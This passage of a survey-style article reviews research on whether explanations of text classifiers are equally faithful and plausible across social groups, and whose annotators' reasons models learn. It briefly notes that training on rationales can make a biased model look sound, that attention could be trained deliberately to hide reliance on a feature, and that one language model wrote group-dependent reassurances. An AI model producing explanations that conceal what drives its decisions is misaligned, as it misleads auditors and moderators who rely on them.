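The researchers also checked whether the penalties merely hide bias. In an ordinary model, when identity words in a comment have high attribution scores, changing the group mentioned tends to change the result, so the scores can help find unfair decisions. After training with a penalty, this still worked for occlusion and for most methods based on the size of gradients. It worked much less well for attention, especially when the penalty had been applied to attention.

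Asking a model about its own bias was less useful than using gradient scores on identity words. When prompted to judge 4,000 of its own decisions about comments mentioning race, Qwen3 called only 86 biased. Changing the group mentioned in the comment affected those 86 less than the rest, with an average unfairness of 0.07 points against 2.59. The half of the decisions with the highest gradient scores had an average unfairness of 5.02 points, against 0.09 for the other half.

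Comparisons between models are harder. Wang and colleagues ranked models by how much they appeared to rely on identity words and checked whether the models with the least apparent reliance were the fairest. The ranking worked for some methods and kinds of bias but not consistently, and it was worse than a random ranking at picking out the fairest model. Swapping the groups mentioned in a few hundred validation comments and measuring the change in output gave a better ranking, often with less computation.

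## Are the explanations equally good for every group?

A classifier can be equally accurate for two groups and still explain its decisions better for one of them, so comparing error rates would not reveal the problem. Suppose it labels 80% of posts correctly, whether they mention women or refugees. Its explanations highlight the insults in posts about women, but often highlight punctuation in posts about refugees. Moderators can quickly check the decisions about women but get no help with those about refugees, so they are more likely to miss mistakes in posts about refugees.

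### Early evidence from tabular data

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that explanation quality varied between groups in four datasets of personal records. The study explained complex models with simpler ones that imitate them, and measured fidelity, which is how closely the simple model's answers match the complex model's. Fidelity is a form of faithfulness because it compares the explanation with the model, not with human reasons.

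The table shows results for neural networks explained by LIME or by a small decision tree. The gaps are average differences in fidelity between groups, in percentage points.

| Prediction | Groups | Gap with LIME | Gap with decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.4 | 2.0 |
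| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 2.4 | 2.3 |

For the bar exam, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served group was 21.4 points below the overall average. The worst-served group was not always the smallest. SHAP showed gaps only when the researchers restricted it to a subset of the inputs, as people often do to keep explanations short.

A gap in fidelity can also hide unfair decisions. Suppose a complex model approves 70% of men and 50% of women, while the simple model meant to explain it approves 65% and 60%. The simple model is 5 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women. These errors differ by 15 points, and the simple model understates the real 20-point gap in approvals by the same amount. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that these two amounts are always equal.

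They also tried adversarial debiasing, in which a second model is trained to predict a person's group and the main model is trained to make that harder. With the decision tree, the fidelity gap fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points for the bar exam and from 2.0 to 1.6 for intensive care. However, once the bar exam model was made to treat racial groups almost equally, it predicted that over 99% of students would pass, and a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer is easy to imitate for any group. When they instead measured how well the tree ranked people, the gaps grew from 5.8 to 7.0 points and from 3.0 to 4.1.

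In a simulation of law school admissions, larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how accurately an admissions officer judged men and women. The simulation relies on figures from an earlier user study of a different task, so it shows how harm could arise but gives little idea of its size.

### Do fairer classifiers give more plausible explanations?

In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2024) used RoBERTa to test whether fairer predictions lead to more plausible explanations, and vice versa.

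One dataset has 10,000 short biographies of people in five medical occupations. In the training data, 91% of the nurses are women and 85% of the surgeons are men. Annotators highlighted the relevant words in 100 biographies. The other dataset has 4,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the task is to predict which of five articles of the human rights convention a state violated. The researchers compared cases against Eastern European states with cases against other states. The rationales for these cases are paragraphs extracted by a program, so they are weaker evidence of human reasoning.

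The researchers tried five ways to make the predictions fairer:

- **Oversampling** repeats examples from the smaller group, such as male nurses.
- **Neutralising** replaces gendered words and names, for example "she" with "they".
- **Group weighting** combines oversampling with extra weight for the group that the model currently handles worse.
- **Score penalty** discourages very large output scores, on the theory that overconfidence comes from relying on a few simple clues.
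- **Easy-example penalty** uses a second classifier to spot texts that the model will almost certainly get right, and makes them count for less.

They also trained three select-then-predict pipelines to improve explanations. The first uses Tao Lei and colleagues' original design. The second adds an adversary that tries to predict the label from the unselected words, which pushes the selector to select all the useful evidence. The third trains the predictor to do as well as a second predictor that sees the whole text, weighted by attention.

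In the table, "worst group" is the F1 score for the group on which the model did worse. "Agreement" measures plausibility. For a ten-word rationale, it is the percentage of those words that are also among the model's ten highest-scoring words.

| Training | Biographies: worst group | Biographies: agreement | Court cases: worst group | Court cases: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5 | 52.0 | 83.1 | 48.8 |
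| Oversampling | 83.8 | 47.8 | 81.8 | 50.5 |
| Neutralising | 82.5 | 48.7 | – | – |
| Group weighting | 84.2 | 48.8 | 80.6 | 49.8 |
| Score penalty | 85.6 | 49.4 | 84.2 | 49.9 |
| Easy-example penalty | 84.5 | 45.5 | 83.6 | 49.2 |
| Original pipeline | 82.2 | 45.7 | 81.3 | 57.1 |
| Pipeline with adversary | 81.8 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 54.0 |
| Pipeline with attention | 82.4 | 50.7 | 82.6 | 50.9 |

Most of the fairness methods did not make the predictions fairer. On the biographies, only the score penalty clearly narrowed the gap between men and women, from 2.0 points to 1.0, but its explanations were less plausible than the ordinary model's. The pipelines made explanations of court cases 2 to 8 points more plausible but did worse than the ordinary model for the worst-served group.

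Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are independent. In the table, the correlation between worst-group F1 and agreement is about 0.5 for the biographies and −0.5 for the court cases. With only eight or nine models per dataset, either correlation could easily be due to chance. The results are evidence against a strong, general link, but they can't rule out a weaker one.

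The pipelines learned to select words without human highlights, so the experiment does not directly test training on human rationales. Agreement is also averaged over all texts, so two models could have the same average even if one gives much better explanations for biographies of men than of women.

Removing information about gender did not make the predictions fairer either. The researchers froze each trained model and taught a small classifier to guess gender from the model's internal vectors. The classifier was right 93.2% of the time with the ordinary model but only 65.4% with the model trained on neutralised text. Yet the model trained on neutralised text had the largest gap in F1 between men and women in the experiment, at 4.2 points.

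Neutralising did help in a version of the training data where all nurses and psychologists were women and all surgeons, dentists and physicians were men. It was the only method compared that could recognise male nurses. The other models gave high scores to words such as "she" and "Mrs". Those words are implausible reasons for assigning an occupation, but they correctly showed that the models relied on gender.

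### Measuring and reducing the gap

Talukdar and colleagues compared explanation quality for eight of the groups targeted in HateXplain. For each group g, they average the AUPRC between the model's word scores and the human highlights, written μ_g. The explanation fairness gap is the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups:

EFG = max_g μ_g − min_g μ_g

With Integrated Gradients, ordinary RoBERTa averaged 0.61 for posts about women and 0.55 for posts about white people, so its gap was 0.06. The other groups' averages don't affect the gap as long as they fall between these two.

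The gap can also arise from how many words annotators highlighted. A model that scored words at random would have an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of words they marked. If they marked 30% of the words in posts about one group and 20% in posts about another, that model would show a gap of about 0.10 even though it treated both groups alike.

Their training method, Fair-REF, gives RoBERTa three output heads that share an encoder. One predicts the label, one predicts which words annotators marked, and the third is an adversary that guesses the target group. The encoder learns to lower

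L_task + λ_rat L_rat − λ_adv L_adv

where the three losses measure errors in the label, the highlight and the guessed group. The minus sign means that the encoder benefits when the adversary guesses badly, while the adversary itself still learns to guess well.

Suppose the adversary gives the correct group a probability of 0.9, so its loss is 0.11. If the encoder hid the group completely and all eight groups were equally common, the adversary could do no better than give each group a probability of 0.125, and its loss would be 2.08. The training program pushes the encoder toward that higher loss with gradient reversal. It calculates the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to each number in the encoder's output, then reverses the gradient's sign before updating the encoder.

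A model with less information about the target group should have less opportunity to use different evidence for different groups, so its word scores should match the highlights about equally well for all of them. This is not guaranteed, because the training loss does not include the gap between groups. Talukdar and colleagues could not minimise that gap directly because it depends on scores computed after training.

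They tested the highlights and the adversary separately and together. Plausibility in the table is average AUPRC.

| Training | Accuracy | Plausibility, Integrated Gradients | Gap, Integrated Gradients | Plausibility, SHAP | Gap, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.748 | 0.55 | 0.058 | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Highlights | 0.756 | 0.58 | 0.052 | 0.50 | 0.043 |
| Adversary | 0.759 | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.49 | 0.028 |
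| Both | 0.763 | 0.59 | 0.030 | 0.52 | 0.020 |

Training on human highlights made explanations more plausible on average but narrowed the gap by only about a tenth. The adversary narrowed the gap by more than a third but hardly changed average plausibility. Neither Integrated Gradients nor SHAP guided the training, so the higher plausibility scores are not simply a result of optimising those scores.

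The full method made explanations more equal across groups without making them worse for the best-served group. Compared with ordinary BERT, it raised plausibility from 0.58 to 0.63 for posts about women and from 0.47 to 0.60 for posts about refugees.

Hiding the target group can reduce accuracy, because the group is sometimes part of what makes a post hateful. When the researchers raised λ_adv from 0.1 to 1.0, the gap under Integrated Gradients fell from 0.048 to 0.024. In one set of results, F1 rose slightly until λ_adv reached 0.5 and then fell by 0.6 points. In another, F1 fell from 75.4% without the adversary to 73.4% at 0.5. The recommended setting of 0.5 might therefore not lower F1 at all, or might lower it by about two points.

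### How certain is the improvement?

Other figures also conflict. Ordinary RoBERTa has an accuracy of 0.692 in the main comparison but 0.748 in the test of separate components. The full method scores 0.763 in both, so its advantage is either 7.1 or 1.5 percentage points. Training time may explain part of the discrepancy. In the main comparison, RoBERTa trained for 10 passes through the data and the full method for 20, whereas the component test used the same settings for every version.

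The gap is 0.058 when training on labels alone. Training with human highlights but no adversary gives a gap of 0.052 in one set of results and 0.061 in another, so the highlights may have slightly narrowed or widened it. The evidence for the adversary is more consistent, since adding it lowers the gap to 0.030 from either figure. Still, Talukdar and colleagues used only one random seed, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

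Small samples for some groups add more uncertainty. The data contain 7,459 entries for Black people but only 1,294 for refugees and 1,249 for white people. Many entries are not independent, because the same post appears once for each group that each annotator named.

The SHAP results use only 1,400 entries. If that sample had the same proportions as the full data, the smallest groups would have about 70 entries each. The reported effect sizes imply that scores for individual entries have a standard deviation of about 0.3. The average for a group of 70 would have a standard error of 0.3 ÷ √70, or about 0.036, which is larger than the full method's SHAP gap of 0.020. Even if the explanations were equally good for every group, noise would produce a gap between the highest and lowest of the eight averages.

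Integrated Gradients gives more precise estimates because the researchers applied it to nearly 27,000 entries. These must include training posts, whose highlights the model was trained on. Average plausibility was only slightly lower on test posts, but the gap between groups could be different on new posts.

### Equal plausibility can hide unequal faithfulness

The explanation fairness gap measures agreement with human highlights, so it can be zero even when explanations are faithful for one group and misleading for another. In this invented example, comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed:

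| | Posts about women | Posts about refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (AUPRC) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.40 | 0.03 |

In posts about refugees, the highlighted insults hardly affect the model's decision, which might depend on the word "refugees" instead. A more faithful explanation would then highlight that word, but this would widen the gap if annotators had marked only the insults. Closing the gap could therefore remove a useful sign that the model relies on the word "refugees".

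*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which a system makes the same wrong diagnosis for a man and a woman with identical symptoms. The explanation for the woman's diagnosis reveals the error, but the explanation for the man's highlights relevant symptoms, so the doctor accepts the diagnosis.

Dhaini and colleagues tested whether explanations of text classifiers differ by gender in faithfulness, stability and simplicity. Some of their data were sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". Across five language models, six attribution methods and several tasks, 72% of 5,040 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and 55% showed one of a meaningful size. Differences remained common when they trained models from scratch on perfectly balanced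 pairs, so biased training data can't be the only cause. They conclude that the attribution methods themselves contribute.

The task may also contribute to these differences, because the models trained from scratch had to identify the gender in each sentence. A model could do this by answering "male" unless it found a female word. Hiding "she" would then change the answer but hiding "he" would not, so comprehensiveness would differ between men and women even if every explanation were correct. Differences were less common, though still frequent, in tasks where gender was not the answer.

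Balagopalan and colleagues warn that forcing faithfulness scores to be equal across groups can make results worse for everyone. They suggest improving explanations for the worst-served group instead. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) propose a stricter test than equal averages. If two cases are alike in everything relevant to the task, their explanations should not depend on the group involved. They argue that even explanations that pass this test may be harder for people in one group to understand or act on.

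### When a language model writes the explanation

Written explanations can be unequal in other ways. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write to people about adverse decisions in lending, employment and education. A separate classifier made the decisions, and each language model received the classifier's three most important SHAP scores along with the person's details. None of the language models had extra training on human explanations for the task. The researchers checked faithfulness by comparing the text with the SHAP scores, which may themselves be imperfect.

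In a dataset of Saudi employees, having one to five years' experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it seems natural that more experience is better. Women were more likely to have this much experience, so only 37% of women got an explanation that correctly showed whether the most important factor helped or hurt them, compared with 70% of men.

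Hiding people's group membership from the language models did not remove such gaps, because the errors came from other details that differ between groups. The two most faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant gaps in faithfulness. This suggests that making explanations more accurate for everyone can sometimes reduce these gaps more than hiding group membership does.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did explain more to some groups than to others. In letters about law school applications, it told 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants that race and gender had played no role. When the researchers changed the stated race of the non-white applicants to white, the 38% fell to 10%. The letters were limited to 250 words, so this statement left less room for useful information. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less important factors when the model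 was given their race and 28.0% when it was not.

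## Whose reasons does the model learn?

Researchers usually compare a model's explanation with one human rationale per text, even when several annotators have marked the text. Those annotators may not belong to the group the text is about. A model could therefore have no explanation fairness gap between posts about women and posts about refugees, yet mostly give the reasons that one group of annotators would give.

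### Same label, different reasons

In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had at least ten people label each of 122 sentence pairs, highlight the important words and explain their choice. In one pair, the first speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer". Two annotators called this a contradiction, one because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. Written explanations for the same label differed in this way for 16 of the pairs.

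Highlights varied much more. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The average alpha for highlights was 0.22 across all annotators, and only 0.25 to 0.31 among annotators who had chosen the same label. Annotators could also highlight the same words for different reasons. In one pair, three annotators highlighted only "simile" and "metaphor" but chose three different labels, because they disagreed about how the two are related.

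*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) adds that individual annotators have distinct habits of reasoning, and that even a full count of how many people chose each label can hide the reasoning behind their choices.

### Merging three highlights

Suppose three people call the post "Go home you lazy people" abusive. Ann highlights "lazy" and Ben highlights "lazy people". Carla highlights "go home", because she has often heard people say it to immigrants. A program can merge their highlights into one target for the model's attention in several ways. The table shows the resulting targets, each scaled to add up to 1.

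| Merging method | go | home | you | lazy | people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Union | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Majority vote removes Carla's reason. A model that reproduced this target would have a token F1 of 1.00 against Ann's highlight, 0.67 against Ben's and 0 against Carla's. With the union, the scores would be 0.40, 0.67 and 0.67, so Carla's rises and Ann's falls. The average keeps "go home" but gives each of its words half the weight of "lazy". It also no longer shows that one person marked both words for a single reason. Keeping only the words that everyone marked would leave nothing.

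Training on all three highlights separately has the same problem, because the explanation loss then merges them. The choice of loss can decide whether a minority's reason affects training. If one annotator in three marked a word, let *a* be the model's score for that word. If the scores can vary freely, the total squared error is (1 − a)² + 2a², which is lowest at a = 1/3, the average. The total absolute error is (1 − a) + 2a, which is lowest at a = 0, the majority vote.

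The effect of a merging rule also depends on how many people highlighted the text. The "at least half" rule that Eilertsen and colleagues use keeps a word if at least two of three people marked it. With only two people, one mark is enough, so the rule becomes a union.

Kamp and colleagues found that ModernBERT's F1 on HateXplain rose by 22% in relative terms with the union of the annotators' highlights and by 14% with only the words everyone had marked. Neither version made a clear difference for BERT. The researchers did not check which annotators' highlights the models matched, so a merging rule could improve accuracy while favouring one group's reasons.

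### Six groups of annotators

Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard collected new highlights for *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* to find out whether models match some groups' reasons better than others'. They recruited 929 annotators who were Black, Latino or white and either under 36 or over 37. They then excluded people who failed an attention check or whose answers didn't match their recruitment records, which left 744 annotators, 124 in each of six groups. Many of the mismatches came from Latino participants who also identified as white, so the final groups are more distinct than they are in the population.

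The annotators worked on 480 customer-review sentences from DynaSent, 263 film-review snippets from SST-2 (a two-label version of SST) and 500 commonsense questions from CoS-E. Each person labelled about ten texts and clicked on the words that supported each label. Each text received one annotation from each group. To keep disagreements about labels from affecting the comparison of reasons, the researchers used only the texts that all six groups had labelled alike. These were 209 texts from DynaSent, 152 from SST-2 and 161 from CoS-E.

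Even on these texts, the groups marked different words. White annotators' highlights were the most similar to other people's on average. Young Black annotators' highlights were the least similar on the two sentiment datasets, but not on CoS-E. Annotators agreed less overall on CoS-E, where it is often less clear which words justify an answer. For a question about where people stand in a line outside, someone who chose "bus depot" could highlight "people standing", "a line outside" or both.

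The researchers then trained 16 transformers on the original labels, leaving out the texts their annotators had seen. They scored each word's importance with attention rollout and with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output among the input words, working backwards through its layers. Within each ethnic group, the models' explanations of sentiment matched older annotators better than younger ones, except on SST-2, where they matched young white annotators better than older white ones. CoS-E showed no large differences between groups. Overall, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that models align best with older and white annotators.

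With relevance propagation, the gap in token F1 between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. Matching a group's labels better did not mean matching its reasons better, so comparing accuracy across groups would not have shown whose reasons a model matched. Larger models were generally more accurate, but their explanations usually agreed less with people's highlights, and the gap between groups was no smaller.

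### Does the gap reflect reasons or the number of words marked?

Some groups marked more words than others, which affects token F1. For each group, the researchers had the model highlight the same average share of words as the group had marked. If the model picked words at random, token F1 would roughly equal that share, so a group that marked more words would get a higher score by chance, as with AUPRC. The next table gives the percentage of words each group marked.

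| Dataset | Black, older | Black, younger | Latino, older | Latino, younger | White, older | White, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 33.7 | 32.5 | 31.5 | 29.8 | 34.7 | 29.1 |
| SST-2 | 32.1 | 25.1 | 30.7 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 32.7 |
| CoS-E | 31.9 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 32.2 | 33.3 | 33.6 |

On the sentiment datasets, older annotators marked more words than younger ones in every ethnic group, except for white annotators on SST-2. The models' results show the same pattern, with the same exception. Random highlights would produce age gaps of roughly 0.056 on DynaSent and 0.076 on SST-2, about as large as the gap the researchers found. On CoS-E, where the models showed little difference, the gap would be only 0.022. The models' average token F1 of 0.29 is also close to what random highlights would give.

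The closer match to older and white annotators may therefore reflect how many words people mark more than whose reasoning the models resemble. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen words would help to separate the two, but Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues did not report one. The number of words marked can't fully explain agreement between annotators. On DynaSent, young Black annotators marked more words than three of the other groups, yet their highlights agreed least with other people's.

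Each text also has only one annotation per group, so the data can't show whether two white annotators over 37 would disagree with each other as much as either would with a young Black annotator.

None of the 16 models was trained on the collected highlights. The experiment measures how closely models that learned from labels match different groups, so it provides no direct evidence about training on rationales. An explanation loss would probably pull a model's scores towards whichever group supplied most of the highlights. The strength of this effect, and whether it would change the model's decisions as well as its explanations, remain untested.

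### Training on graded highlights

In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues trained models on highlights merged in different ways. They used HateXplain and a Brazilian dataset of 7,000 Instagram comments that two experts annotated. They tried majority vote, the union, randomly sampled words and what they call soft targets. A soft highlight is the average of the annotators' highlights, and a soft label is the average of their labels. If two of three people call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, the soft label is 0.67 hateful and 0.33 offensive.

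The table shows their results with supervised rational attention. "Label distance" is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and the annotators' choices, where 0 is a perfect match. Only the last row uses soft labels.

| Highlights | English: accuracy | English: token F1 | English: label distance | Portuguese: accuracy | Portuguese: token F1 | Portuguese: label distance |
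|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.180 | 0.904 | 0.745 | 0.061 |
| Union | 0.674 | 0.612 | 0.124 | 0.897 | 0.556 | 0.063 |
| Random words | 0.659 | 0.635 | 0.131 | 0.904 | 0.535 | 0.061 |
| Soft, with KL divergence | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.120 | 0.909 | 0.655 | 0.048 |

In English, soft targets brought the model's probabilities closer to the spread of human labels and made its explanations slightly more plausible, but lowered accuracy by about one point. In Portuguese, they slightly improved both accuracy and the match to the spread of human labels, but majority highlights gave clearly more plausible explanations. With soft targets, comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, fell from 0.417 to 0.406 in English and from 0.454 to 0.388 in Portuguese.

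Muscato and colleagues have limited evidence for their conclusion that softer targets generally do better. They used a single random seed, and the soft versions changed both the labels and the highlights. In English, training on majority labels with random highlights produced most of the improvement in label distance, so learning from annotators' different reasons can't be the main explanation.

One HateXplain post attacks supporters of immigration as "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators called it hate speech. The third called it offensive and was the only one to mark "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". The model trained on majority highlights left out all three words, while a model trained on soft targets, which reflect every annotator's view, included them. The soft-target model also gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7, although only one of the three annotators had chosen that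 label. In this case, training on everyone's views moved the model closer to the minority annotator and did not reproduce the annotators' proportions.

Agreement was also low when five people of different ages, genders and nationalities rated the soft model's highlights on 40 posts. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, their plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5. So a plausibility score depends on both who judges the explanation and who wrote the reference.

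Another option is to teach a model to reproduce each annotator separately. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) gave a classifier a learned vector for each of four annotators, along with information such as age and nationality. They then trained a second model to write the explanation each annotator would give, and report that F1 for the labels rose from 70.5 to over 92. This gain is hard to interpret, because training the explanation model did not change the classifier's parameters. Three of the annotators were Chinese master's students and the fourth was a German postdoctoral researcher, and the paper rightly draws no conclusions about groups.

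### Feedback from a group may not help that group most

A study of labels suggests that recruiting more annotators from a neglected group may not be enough to remedy the neglect. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 people pairs of similar, often toxic comments about different groups. Participants said whether it would be unfair to delete only one of the two comments, and predicted what the average American would say.

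People's own answers differed significantly by age, politics and education. For example, the odds of accepting different treatment were 21% lower for people whose education ended with high school than for people with a bachelor's degree. Such differences may be smaller for typical comments, because the researchers chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

Lerner and colleagues then trained BERT classifiers on each group's predictions about the average American, because there were too few personal opinions to train on. Models trained on a group's answers usually did not predict that group best. The next table gives balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the two possible answers. Guessing would score 50%.

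| Trained on answers from | Tested on under 38 | Tested on 38 and over | Tested on non-white | Tested on white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People under 38 | 60.5% | 62.9% | – | – |
| People 38 and over | 55.0% | 59.1% | – | – |
| Non-white people | – | – | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| White people | – | – | 58.4% | 66.5% |

The model trained on younger people's answers predicted older people's answers better than the model trained on older people's own answers did. Differences in the amount of data and in how consistently each group answered may explain such results.

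How the researchers combined the groups mattered more. When a model is trained on all the answers, whoever supplied the most answers has the most influence. Lerner and colleagues instead trained a separate model on each group and gave the models equal votes. Predictions improved significantly for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and did not get significantly worse for any. Equal voting might also help with rationales, but their data contain only labels, and no one seems to have tested it on highlights.

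Newer work on content moderation also finds that models match some annotators' labels more closely than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) profiled models on three datasets and compared them with annotators from a fourth. The closest group of annotators was from Oceania, and the furthest was from Sub-Saharan Africa.

### Error, expertise and prejudice

The case for preserving disagreement is weaker if much of it is error. Some of the variation in highlights comes from how the software lets people select words. Jiang and colleagues let people drag across whole phrases, and only 57% of the highlighted words appeared in the written explanations. They cite an earlier experiment in which agreement increased when people had to click on each word separately.

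*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates annotators' mistakes from real differences in interpretation. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a reason for every label, producing 1,933 label-reason pairs. They later judged whether each reason, including their own, supported its label. An annotator who rejects their own earlier reason has probably made a mistake, while a reason that others accept probably reflects a legitimate reading. Agreement rose substantially after this second round, so some of the original disagreement was error.

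It is sometimes unclear whether an annotator made a mistake or understood the boundary between two labels differently. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes an annotator who gave the same reason twice, that nothing established the scene was in Colorado, but labelled the pair neutral the first time and a contradiction the second.

Models could also learn from experts, who may know things that crowd workers miss, but experts disagree too. For *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two human rights lawyers to mark the facts relevant to the outcome of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement on which words to mark averaged 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, another scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On average, one lawyer marked 485 words per alleged violation and the other marked 373.

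Xu and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to missing legal context, such as which part of an article the applicant had invoked, so better instructions might help more than extra expertise. On hate speech, the two Brazilian experts agreed on words more closely than HateXplain's annotators did (alpha of 0.62 versus 0.49). But the texts and labels differ, and two people with similar training can agree because they overlook the same things.

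The most difficult objection is that preserving every view also preserves prejudice. Suppose one annotator in three calls "My Muslim neighbours invited us to dinner" abusive and marks "Muslim". A majority vote discards this judgement, but soft targets teach the classifier that the post might be abusive and that "Muslim" is part of the reason. The calculation that keeps Carla's "go home" also keeps this highlight. No formula for merging ones and zeros can separate the two, because in each case one person marked the text and two did not.

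Written reasons could help with that choice. Carla can explain that people use the phrase to tell immigrants they don't belong, and others can check whether this is true. The annotator who marked "Muslim" would have to defend the claim that naming a religion is abusive. In Lerner and colleagues' study, by contrast, someone who accepted treating two comments differently might have been prejudiced or might have thought that one would do more harm, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which. Still, a majority that decides which reasons are valid can again exclude experiences that only a minority has had. Project leaders have to decide whose objections count, and should state that decision openly instead of leaving it to a merging rule.

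### What a dataset would need to record

A dataset that could settle whose reasons a model learns would keep each person's label, highlight and written reason separate. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) takes this approach to ethical judgements: annotators could choose several moral principles, and *Agreement Is Not Alignment* keeps the full distribution of their choices. The dataset would also need:

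- **Annotators' backgrounds**, with several people from each group marking the same text, so that researchers can compare differences between groups with differences inside them.
- **Repeat annotations** by the same people. In *VariErr NLI*, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), annotators judged the reasons two months later without knowing who had written them.
- **The group each text is about**, since people may give different reasons when a post attacks their own group.
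- **The instructions and marking software**, which affect how many words people mark.

Researchers could then train the same model several times on the same texts and labels, changing only which group's highlights it learns from. Each group would need to contribute the same number of highlights, and the researchers would also train models on random words matched for length. They would then test every model on new texts, using attribution methods that had not guided the training, to see whether its explanations had moved towards the group that supplied its highlights. If the explanations differed between models, the choice of annotators would affect what users see, and if the labels differed too, that choice would also affect which posts get removed.

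## What can a user or a regulator conclude from such an explanation?

Suppose developers train a classifier on human highlights, and it flags the post "My Muslim neighbour called me an idiot for missing the match". The word "Muslim" caused the flag, but the explanation on screen is "idiot". How useful that explanation is depends on the reader.

A content moderator has to decide whether the post breaks the rules. A plausible highlight is enough for this decision, because it draws attention to the insult and the full text shows that the writer is reporting the insult rather than making it. But a moderator with hundreds of posts to review may also use the highlight to decide how far to trust the flag, and for that the highlight needs to be faithful.

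The person who wrote the post needs to know what to change or contest. If they delete "idiot" and repost, the classifier will flag the post again. They need a faithful explanation in terms they can understand.

An auditor looking for discrimination wants to know whether mentioning Muslims makes the classifier more likely to flag a text. The plausibility of the explanations doesn't help answer this and can mislead the auditor, because a sample of explanations that all point to insults would suggest that the classifier ignores religion, even if it doesn't.

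### Which explanations people prefer

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) tested whether people prefer explanations from a model trained on human rationales. They compared two similar networks that give each sentence a weight. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace's network learns these weights from human rationales, while the other learned them from labels alone. Both trained on 1,800 of Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews. On 200 other reviews, accuracy was 90.0% with rationales and 88.5% without.

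Workers on Mechanical Turk saw two copies of a review and its classification. Each copy highlighted the three sentences that one of the networks weighted most, and the workers chose the copy whose highlighted sentences better supported the classification. The researchers accepted an answer once at least two reliable workers agreed on it.

On the 166 reviews that both networks classified correctly, workers preferred the rationale-trained network's sentences 43% of the time, preferred those of the network trained only on labels 20% of the time, and judged the rest equal. In the examples that Strout and colleagues give, the label-only network tended to pick sentences about the plot, which reveal little about the reviewer's opinion. Workers still preferred its sentences to randomly chosen ones, by 57% to 16%, so attention can produce fairly convincing explanations without human highlights.

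The workers already knew the classification and judged only how well the sentences supported it, so the experiment measured plausibility. It could not show whether the explanations help people notice mistakes, since every classification was correct.

### When the classification is wrong

Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both networks got wrong. The rationale-trained network tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other highlighted more sentences that supported the right one. The researchers call the sample too small to be conclusive. Judging from their accuracy figures, it contained about nine reviews.

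The pattern is still worrying, because a moderator who sees good support for a wrong decision is less likely to question it. Training on human rationales could therefore make a biased model look sound. A developer could even deliberately train attention weights to hide a model's reliance on a feature.

However, if most of a model's explanations make sense, a strange one stands out. When an explanation highlights only the word "Muslim", the moderator has good reason to look again.

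Whether the risk or the benefit is greater depends on how often sensible explanations accompany wrong decisions. In the following invented example, 80% of a classifier's flags are correct. A highlight is "sensible" if a moderator would accept it as evidence of abuse, and "odd" otherwise.

| | Trained on labels | Trained on highlights, only explanations change | Trained on highlights, decisions change too |
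|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags with a sensible highlight | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong flags with a sensible highlight | 35% | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that a flag with a sensible highlight is correct | 89% | 81% | 93% |
| Chance that a flag with an odd highlight is correct | 65% | 67% | 22% |
| Wrong flags found by rechecking only odd highlights | 65% | 10% | 70% |

In the middle column, nearly every flag has a sensible highlight, so seeing one raises the chance that the flag is correct only from 80% to 81%. A moderator who rechecked only the flags with odd highlights would miss nine out of ten mistakes. In the last column, the model relies more on the marked words, so a sensible highlight is real evidence that the flag is correct, and an odd one is a strong sign that it is wrong.

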